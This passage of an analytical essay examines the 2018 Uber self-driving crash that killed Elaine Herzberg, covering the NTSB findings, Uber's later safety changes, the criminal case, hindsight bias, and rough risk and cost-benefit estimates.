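Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, voted for the report and added his own statement six days later. He objected to calling the event an accident because he reserved that word for things nobody can foresee. He wrote that this was "a crash that was predictable and avoidable", and that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

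Landsberg based this on the general facts that the ADS was at an early stage, people are notoriously poor at monitoring automation, and distracted driving is common. He also cited NTSB research showing that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70% happen between intersections. At least about 45% of pedestrian deaths must therefore happen both in the dark and between intersections. A developer deciding which fatal pedestrian crashes to prepare for would have put a person crossing mid-block at night among the first.

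These figures show what kind of pedestrian death was most likely, but not how likely one was in Uber's programme. The full board was more restrained than Landsberg. It said people crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk" in urban testing, but made no finding that the crash itself was predictable.

Another part of Landsberg's statement conflicts with the leaked figures. He wrote that Uber ATG had decided it didn't need a second person because "everything was going so well" and the tablet had made tagging easier. He added that the car was "performing as well or better than expected". But Wakabayashi reported in the New York Times that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions, and Miller put the actual distance at one to three miles.

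The published figures are from March 2017 and March 2018, so the cars may have looked more promising when Uber removed the second operator in autumn 2017. Landsberg may also have been describing how managers felt rather than how the cars performed. But the final report contains no performance figures to support him, and Uber cited the tablet and its wish to run more cars, not good driving, when it explained the change to the NTSB.

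Landsberg blamed the decision on "automation complacency", as if managers had come to trust a reliable car too much. If the cars were doing badly, pressure to drive more miles is a more convincing explanation. Poor performance would also strengthen his case that the crash was predictable.

### What Uber changed

During the nine-month break in its road tests, Uber ATG carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one. The law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led the external review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Their report cited the psychologist James Reason's warning that an organisation has to build a safety culture gradually, through practical measures, and does not gain one overnight from a brush with disaster.

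The internal review recommended that Uber ATG "consistently" require new software to pass tests offline and on a track before it ran on public roads, which suggests that the division had not always done so. It also recommended measures of operator performance that would reward safety.

Uber resumed road tests on 20 December 2018. The table compares the new arrangements with those at the time of the crash and shows whether anyone is known to have asked Uber for them beforehand.

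| December 2018 | March 2018 | Known request before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators in each car | One | Yes, from Miller and other staff |
| Top speed of 25 mph | 45 mph in Tempe | None |
| A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh | Five test locations | Miller had asked for up to 85% fewer cars |
| A camera that detects inattention as it happens | A camera whose footage managers rarely checked | None |
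| Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) on during automated driving | Off | None |
| No action suppression, and hard braking even if it can only soften a crash | A one-second delay, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | None |
| Any employee can ask for testing to stop | No such channel in the policies the NTSB described | Yes, from Miller, in a stronger form |
| At least 30 hours of new training and assessment before driving a test car | A three-week course | Miller had asked for better training |

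Staff had therefore asked for several of the organisational changes, but there is no published record of anyone asking for the changes to the brakes. As a manager in the truck programme, Miller would have noticed how many people sat in a car, but he might not have known what its software did in the last second before a collision.

#### A second person with a safety role

Uber gave its operators a new title, "mission specialist", and defined the two jobs more clearly. The person in the passenger seat still tagged events but now also had to act as a "redundant monitor" of the road and the automated driving system. After the crash, an Uber spokeswoman had insisted that the old co-pilots were never responsible for safety, but nine months later the company made safety an explicit part of the role.

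The extra person also takes up less of the driver's attention than before. The driver no longer has to use the tablet, and Uber ATG trained the pairs in how to communicate. It also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The old limit was ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half.

#### A camera that responds

The new attention monitor may be the change most relevant to Vasquez's last drive. If the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, and the new system would almost certainly have sounded a chime then and alerted her supervisor.

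Whether that would have saved Herzberg depends on how Vasquez or a supervisor would have responded. The chime might have made Vasquez put the phone away. If not, a supervisor who saw the report immediately would have had more than 20 minutes to call her back, but one who reviewed it at the end of the shift would have been too late. Uber ATG told investigators that it used the system for coaching, which doesn't require an immediate response.

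#### Braking at 25 mph

Uber ATG had introduced action suppression because it feared false alarms. It removed the delay gradually, and reported that this had not increased hard braking for hazards that weren't there.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from cars driving at no more than 25 mph, so it doesn't show that the same settings would have worked on Mill Avenue. At the ADS's old braking limit of 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 95 feet from 45 mph. A slower car can get much closer to an uncertain object before it would need to brake hard, which gives its software more time to rule out a false alarm.

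#### Who can stop the tests

Under what Uber ATG called "concern reporting", any employee could raise a safety problem and request a suspension of testing. Miller had proposed that everyone on the project be able to ground the fleet themselves, whereas a request works only if a manager acts on it. Miller's own email was a request to change the tests, and there is no record that Uber changed anything in the five days before the crash.

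The new management structure gave such requests a better chance. Uber ATG created a separate safety department under someone with long experience in the field and moved operational safety and training into it. The people responsible for safety no longer answered to those running the tests.

#### Slow progress on the SMS

Building the safety management system (SMS) took longer than changing the cars. When investigators visited in May 2019, the system was at an early stage, and the head of operational safety expected it to take four or five years to complete. The NTSB concluded that the SMS plan, along with closer supervision of operators, "begins to address" the failings that had contributed to the crash. Its only recommendation to Uber ATG was to finish the SMS.

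In testimony to the Senate in November 2019, the NTSB (2019) acknowledged Uber ATG's improvements but said it remained concerned about safety culture elsewhere in the industry. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information.

There is little evidence of how well the new programme worked. At the time of the final report, 11 months after the restart, Uber ATG was still testing only on its one-mile loop, and a clean record there would be weak evidence of safety on faster and busier roads. But the changes show that Uber could have run a more cautious programme, since it put most of them in place within nine months.

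### The criminal case

Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves. The criminal case took more than five years.

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have handled a death in Tempe, but it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving in 2016. It stepped aside because of the possible conflict of interest, and the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The case against the operator went back to Maricopa County for further investigation.

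A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial jury heard the dispute over which phone she had been looking at, or decided how far Uber's decisions reduced her guilt.

The prosecutor's decision not to charge Uber came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture, so the prosecutor did not have the most thorough public account of how Uber had run its tests. Those findings might not have changed the decision, because bad management is not in itself a crime and the NTSB can call something a contributing factor without establishing criminal guilt.

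The case for holding Vasquez responsible is straightforward. Her main job was to watch the road, she spent a third of the drive looking down, and she knew phone use was prohibited. Landsberg stressed this last point, although he also blamed complacency, Uber's management and federal regulators.

Even accepting all of that, her defenders can object that she was the only person to face criminal punishment. Uber ATG had put her alone in a car with restricted emergency braking and had almost no system for noticing when she stopped paying attention. It had already caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule. The three former operators in an article archived by the AI Incident Database agreed that more attention to such human factors could have prevented the death.

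Both arguments are sound, but convicting Vasquez did very little to make test cars safer. If she had stayed at home that night, another operator would have driven a similar car under the same weak supervision, and some other operators also used their phones. Restoring the second person and monitoring operators' attention reduced the risk in every car.

### The 2020 warning and the sale to Aurora

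In 2020 another manager in the self-driving division emailed a long warning, this time to Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive. The manager wrote that the division had failed to make meaningful progress for so long that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". Efrati, who had published Miller's email, reported on this one in The Information about three weeks later.

The manager complained that the car "doesn't drive well" and struggled with simple routes and manoeuvres, so "disaster" could as easily mean the commercial failure of a very expensive project as a fatal crash. The quoted passages don't support treating it as a second prediction of such a crash. Miller's email two years earlier was much more clearly about safety.

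Efrati reported that after five years and about $2.5 billion, Uber had a car that couldn't drive more than half a mile without encountering a problem. This is poor evidence that the cars had got worse since March 2017, when they averaged 0.8 miles per intervention. A "problem" may include jerky braking or an awkward turn that didn't require a takeover, and Uber had also changed its software, routes and safety rules since the crash. The figure is better evidence that the car was nowhere near ready to carry passengers without an operator, especially as the manager inside the division gave a similar account.

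Khosrowshahi had less reason to treat such an email as routine than Meyhofer had in 2018. By then, one of the division's cars had killed someone, the NTSB had criticised its management, and Miller's warning was public. Efrati wrote that critics were asking why Khosrowshahi hadn't held the team accountable.

Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, a rival developer of self-driving vehicles, in December 2020. A month earlier, the blogger rstuartcih (2020) had asked in *Safety Culture in the News* why Uber would sell it, and quoted the NTSB's findings about its safety culture. The crash probably played a part, since it had stopped the road tests for nine months and then confined them to a single short loop. But the cost and slow progress that Efrati described would have been good reasons to sell even if nobody had died. Uber ATG had expected to finish its safety management system by 2024,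 more than three years after Uber agreed to the sale.

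## Whether the warnings pointed to this crash

Landsberg's claim that the crash was "predictable" could mean that by March 2018 Uber's testing carried a high risk of some serious crash, or that the signs pointed to this kind of crash, in which a car hits someone crossing the road while its only operator is looking down. These claims need separate evidence, and some signs support only one of them.

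### The signs side by side

| Sign | Who could see it, and when | Link to Herzberg's death | Cost of acting on it | What Uber or Arizona did before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent takeovers | Uber throughout; the public from March 2017 | Weak: they showed that the software was immature, not that operators were inattentive | Fewer miles on public roads | Uber set a 13-mile target and kept driving |
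| Removal of the second operator | Uber and its staff from September 2017; anyone who looked into the cars | Strong: Vasquez had no colleague to watch the road or notice her phone | $3 million to $5 million a year, or up to half the cars | Uber went ahead despite objections |
| Phone violations | Uber's managers from April 2017 | Strong: the same kind of lapse | About 21 hours of supervisors' time a week in Tempe | Uber dismissed nine operators and retrained nine, but rarely checked the video |
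| Miller's email | Seven executives and lawyers from 13 March 2018 | Mixed: strong on crews and supervision, weak on accidents | Up to 85% of the fleet's mileage | A manager promised a review |
| Known software limits | Uber's engineers, by November 2017 for the braking rule | Strong: the car predicted the wrong path and didn't brake | Engineering time, and more false alarms or lower speeds | Uber relied on the operator |
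| Public incidents | Anyone from December 2016 | Weak: red lights and a collision that was not Uber's fault | A permit scheme, and perhaps some of Uber's business | Arizona let the tests continue |

The signs most closely linked to Herzberg's death were mostly inside the company. Knowledge of them was divided between supervisors, who knew about the phone use, and engineers, who knew about the brakes. Meyhofer, as head of the division, could have asked about both.

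*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) identifies two other warning signs that attracted less attention. Uber had disbanded a small group of drivers who tested the cars in especially difficult situations, and in late 2017 a car's frequent braking and swerving reportedly gave an operator a mild concussion.

### A high risk of some serious crash

Whether the risk was "high" depends on what it is compared with. American roads at the time had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet driving 84,000 miles a week would be involved in a death about once every 19 years. A programme ten times as dangerous would be involved in one about every two years.

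The leaked figures allow a rough estimate of how much Uber depended on its operators. If 2% to 8% of critical interventions prevented a collision, the operators would have been preventing 9 to 34 collisions a week at the March 2017 intervention rate and the fleet's later mileage. Most of those collisions would have been minor, but the operators still had to prevent nearly all of them.

The software may have improved since then, but probably not by much. Macrae describes Miller's figure of one to three miles as "raw miles per intervention" over the three weeks before the crash. "Raw" suggests that it counts every takeover, so it is probably comparable with the figure of 0.8 miles from a year earlier.

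Uber's own crash records are more reassuring. In roughly three million automated miles, its cars hit something only twice before they hit Herzberg. If operators had often missed dangerous situations, there should have been more such crashes, even with some gaps in the records. But the records leave out at least two incidents from Miller's email in which the operator seems to have acted too late.

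This evidence shows that Uber had no good reason to think the risk was low. The company depended on its operators' attention, had caught about one in 20 of them using phones, and hardly ever checked the rest. The evidence is not enough to show that Uber's testing was ten times as dangerous as ordinary driving.

In April 2019, according to The Truth About Cars, Miller published a study that compared California's crash reports with data on ordinary drivers. He concluded that self-driving test cars caused more injuries per mile than the average motorist with a few years' experience. The study adds little to the case against Uber, because Miller wrote it after the crash, he worked for a company with a rival approach, and Uber did most of its testing outside California.

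### How little one death establishes

It is tempting to treat Herzberg's death as proof that the risk was high. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of at least one in *m* miles is

P = 1 − e^(−rm)

where *rm* is the expected number of deaths and e^(−rm) is the chance of none.

Uber's exact total mileage by 18 March 2018 isn't public. Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reports more than one million miles after the first year, and Intelligent Transport's *Uber has chosen NVIDIA technology for self-driving vehicles* reports more than two million. Three million is an extrapolation from the fleet's pace in late 2017. At a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 0.036 deaths would be expected over three million miles, with a 3.5% chance of at least one. Over two million miles, the chance would be 2.4%.

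A death was therefore unlikely if Uber's cars were as safe as average traffic. But the chance that they were more dangerous also depends on how safe they seemed before the crash, so it isn't simply 96.5%. Suppose someone had thought the cars were equally likely to be as safe as average or ten times as dangerous. At ten times the average rate, the chance of a death in three million miles is about 30%, which is 8.5 times the chance at the average rate. After the crash, that person should put the chance that the cars were ten times as dangerous at about 90%. Someone who had started out more confident in Uber would arrive at a lower figure.

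One death is even weaker evidence of how dangerous the cars were. Uber's record of one death in three million miles works out to 33 per 100 million miles, or 28 times the national rate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 186 per 100 million, which ranges from safer than average American driving to about 150 times as deadly.

The odds also depend on which deaths and which companies are counted. About one in six American road deaths was a pedestrian's, so the chance of a pedestrian death in three million miles of average driving was about 0.6%. That makes Uber look much worse, but nobody would have counted only pedestrian deaths if a car had killed its own operator. Singling out Uber creates a similar problem, because several companies were testing and people would have examined whichever one had the first death. If the whole industry had driven ten million miles, for example,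 the chance of a death somewhere would have been about 11% at the national rate.

If Herzberg had lived, Uber's record of no deaths in three million miles would have been equally weak evidence of safety. The upper limit on the death rate, at 95% confidence, would still have been about 100 per 100 million miles.

### This kind of crash

A warning sign pointed to this kind of crash only if it involved at least one of the same causes: the wrongly predicted path, the withheld braking or the inattentive lone operator.

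Someone with access to the engineers' emails and the supervisors' files could have connected those causes before the crash. Uber ATG trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, its engineers had left hard braking to the operators, and managers had caught some operators on their phones.

Macrae makes the point about pedestrians most strongly. He argues that operators regularly met people crossing mid-block, but that Uber doesn't seem to have studied these encounters closely or used them to improve the software. He calls this "insensitivity to experience". The public record supports his claim about the encounters better than his claim about Uber's response, because the weekly lists of software problems that Uber's team leaders heard about have not been published in full.

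However, the same files would also have supported predictions of other accidents. A car had already driven along a sidewalk in Pittsburgh, and a developer had worried about a toddler in a car park. Several cars had reportedly stopped for shadows, which could have caused a serious rear-end crash. If one of these problems had led to the first death, people would now cite different warnings. The warnings suggested that a crash like Herzberg's was one of several plausible accidents, and perhaps the most likely fatal one.

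The takeover rate, the red lights in San Francisco and the damage Miller reported are evidence that the programme was badly run or unfinished, but they don't point to this kind of crash.

### Whether acting would have saved Herzberg

Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car, according to Macrae. At her walking speed of about 4 mph, that would have taken roughly a third of a second.

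A longer briefing or one more red light would have saved Elaine Herzberg by shifting the car's timing, so it is too easy to say that some change would have saved her. A more useful question is whether a change would have prevented the collision if the car had still met her at the same place and moment.

A second operator would probably have prevented the collision. Vasquez would have been much less likely to watch a show with a colleague beside her, and the colleague might have seen Herzberg. Visual Expert objects that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision. But the driver didn't need to stop completely, because slowing down could have given Herzberg time to get clear. Braking at 3 m/s², as one might for a red light, would have delayed the car by a third of a second if it had begun 1.8 seconds before impact. Herzberg was in plain view on a straight road 3.9 seconds before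 impact, so an attentive driver had about two seconds to react. Still, a second operator would not have guaranteed safety, since Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco when there were probably two employees on board.

Regular video checks might have helped. They had a good chance of catching Vasquez if she often used her phone at the wheel, but if she first did so that night, they could have helped only by deterring her. Simply dismissing all 18 operators who broke the phone rule would not have helped, because she wasn't one of them.

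Miller's proposals included a second operator in each car, so they probably would have prevented the crash if Uber had adopted them in the five days between his warning and the crash. The proposed 85% cut in mileage would have made the encounter with the pedestrian less likely, but it would not have made it safer if it still happened.

**Fixing the known software limits** probably would have saved her too. Volvo's own braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of 20 simulations, and Uber's later software avoided her in Uber's replay of the crash. But these fixes took engineering work that Uber would have had to start well before March. Until they were ready, Uber could have driven the cars more slowly or kept them off roads where people often crossed mid-block.

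Raising the number of miles between takeovers probably would not have prevented the crash, unless Uber had stopped driving on public roads until it met its target. Engineers could have reached the 13-mile target by fixing common problems, such as those in construction zones, without fixing a rare problem like the one in this crash.

Responding to the public incidents probably wouldn't have prevented the crash either. The obvious response to a car running a red light is to fix how it handles traffic lights. Arizona could have required two operators per car, but nothing in those incidents suggested that rule.

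### Reading the signs with the outcome known

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them who had won, then asked them to judge how likely each possible outcome was as if they didn't know. They still rated the outcome they had been given as much more likely than people who hadn't been told did.

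In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same effect on judgements of blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants saw equivalent evidence but learned that a flood had happened. Most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

Coverage of Uber shows a similar shift. In March 2017 Morris treated the leaked takeover rate mainly as evidence that Uber was behind its competitors. A year later, six days after Herzberg's death, he described the programme's "troubling signs" as "rampant". The 2017 figures were the same, but he had learned more by then, including that Uber had removed the second operator, so not all of the change was hindsight.

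Other accounts also made stronger claims than the evidence supports. *Automotive News*, in a passage quoted by The Truth About Cars, called Miller's email "prescient", though the published passages don't predict a death. Gonzalez's article, *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says*, has a subheading that Uber's cars "could not go 13 miles without drivers intervening". But the 13-mile target was an average, and a car that met it exactly would still go more than 13 miles between interventions about 37% of the time.

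Some signs before the crash were reassuring, though such signs get less attention after a death. Transport Topics described Uber's first year of self-driving as "relatively accident free". It also reported that Uber's car in the March 2017 Tempe collision was in self-driving mode and not at fault. Anand reported 449 miles without a critical intervention on one Arizona loop.

Similar signs get less attention when no death follows. Apple's cars disengaged about once a mile in 2018, and Google employees slept in its prototypes at highway speed in 2013, but few people study either episode as a warning. Judging how well such signs predict a fatal crash requires knowing how often they also appear at companies without one, and nobody has published that comparison.

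A commentary on Robohub strongly criticises Uber for failing at something as basic as stopping for a pedestrian. But it also argues that failures are to be expected in prototypes, because developers test on public roads to find and fix such problems and know no other way to do it.

Hindsight can't have influenced some of the warnings, though, because they came before the crash. Miller asked for a second operator, and other staff had objected when Uber removed one. The NTSB had already asked carmakers for better ways to detect inattentive drivers.

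The outcome may still have influenced which requests people remember. If Uber's staff made 50 suggestions about safety that winter, the two or three that matched the crash would now look far-sighted. Miller's email contains several proposals that had little to do with how Herzberg died. This objection is weakest for the request for a second operator, because several people independently asked for one and Uber had used two-person crews until a few months earlier.

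### Precautions that didn't need a prediction

Another way to avoid hindsight is to ask whether a precaution was worth its cost given what Uber knew beforehand. When American transport officials assessed safety measures in those years, they valued preventing a death at about $10 million. That figure leaves out injuries and the damage a death would do to Uber, but it allows a rough test.

A second operator in every car would have cost $3 million to $5 million a year, which would have been worth spending if it prevented one death every two to three years. The fleet drove about 4.4 million miles a year, so a second operator could have prevented that many deaths only if testing with one operator was at least six to ten times as deadly as ordinary driving. That was plausible in early 2018, but a reasonable manager could have doubted it.

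Checking the video is much easier to justify. Reviewing five minutes a week for each of Uber's 400 operators would have taken about 33 hours a week and cost roughly $70,000 a year at $40 an hour. That would be worth paying if it prevented one death every 140 years. Even if Uber's cars were only as dangerous as average traffic, they would have been involved in a death about every 19 years, so the checks would have needed to prevent only about 13% of those deaths.

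Uber therefore had good reason to watch the footage, even without foreseeing Herzberg's death or thinking its cars unusually dangerous. Its decision not to watch is the hardest to defend on what it knew at the time, although changing some of its other decisions would have been more likely to save her.

### Why the warnings went unheeded

The sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that disasters have an *incubation period*, in which events that conflict with an organisation's beliefs build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. People may miss the danger because each holds only part of the information, or because they are focused on a different problem.

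Turner's account fits how Uber's safeguards disappeared. One team restricted the brakes at about the same time as another assigned operators to work alone, and according to one engineer, teams often didn't know what others had disabled. Managers were also worried about mileage and a smooth ride. But the account fits less well with Miller and the operators, who understood part of the danger and told their superiors.

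Diane Vaughan's explanation comes from her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because the shuttles returned safely, the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

The reply Miller got about the near-collision in November, that "incidents like that happen all of the time", is almost a textbook example of the normalisation of deviance. Retraining half of the operators caught using phones, when the rules called for dismissal, may be another. But normalisation is gradual, and Uber removed the second operator through a deliberate decision over a few weeks. Uber ATG also had no formal safety plan, so in many areas it had no standard to depart from, whereas NASA had detailed safety procedures.

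Both theories are easy to apply after a disaster, since almost any large organisation has ignored some complaints and broken some rules. A simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that Uber was producing more incidents than its staff could study, which Macrae calls a "learning lag". He proposes that a company test only as much as it can learn from, and quotes Miller's blunter version, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

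Managers may also have understood the warnings and decided that fast progress was worth the risk. That would be a worse failure than not noticing, and better reporting wouldn't fix it, because the people receiving the reports would already be willing to accept the danger. Meeting notes from the winter of 2017–18 might show whether this happened, but Uber has not published any.

### Academic analyses of the crash

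In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues used the crash to compare eight ways of investigating road accidents. They preferred AcciMap, a diagram that arranges decisions and events by level, from the equipment up to governments and international bodies, with arrows between those that influenced each other. Their map has 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events.

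AcciMap's top ranking is weak evidence in its favour, because several of the criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and the researchers rated the methods' practicality themselves. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same result with most of these methods. AcciMap also failed one of Rasmussen's criteria because it can't show a system drifting from safe to unsafe over time, which is a serious gap when studying warnings.

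Stanton and colleagues worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories, which led to some mistakes. They wrote that the road had no lighting and that Herzberg died in hospital, but the NTSB later found otherwise. Their main recommendations still hold up. They suggested that two drivers regularly swap tasks, with one always watching the road, and that phones go in the glovebox before the car moves. The glovebox rule would have cost nothing, and a colleague could have enforced it.

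Macrae had much more material: 48 documents, including 18 from the NTSB's investigation and 23 press reports. He coded them and sorted the failures into 24 patterns under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew and didn't know) and cultural. His analysis includes Miller's email, which the NTSB's final report does not. He found signs of "concern quashing", his term for staff feeling discouraged from raising safety problems or lacking the authority to stop the tests.

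Macrae calls his framework provisional, and some of its sources are anonymous. Because it identifies 24 patterns at only one company, it can't show which of them made a death more likely and which are common throughout the industry. He also overstates one finding, writing that Volvo's brakes "would likely" have prevented the death, where the NTSB wrote only "might".

The analyses disagree most about the operator. The NTSB ranked Vasquez's inattention above Uber's management as a cause. Stanton and colleagues reject the idea of a single point of failure and spread their 21 recommendations across every level of the system. Visual Expert agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but argues that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. The analyses disagree much less about the lack of a second operator. The NTSB, Macrae, and Stanton and colleagues all treat working alone as a weakness.
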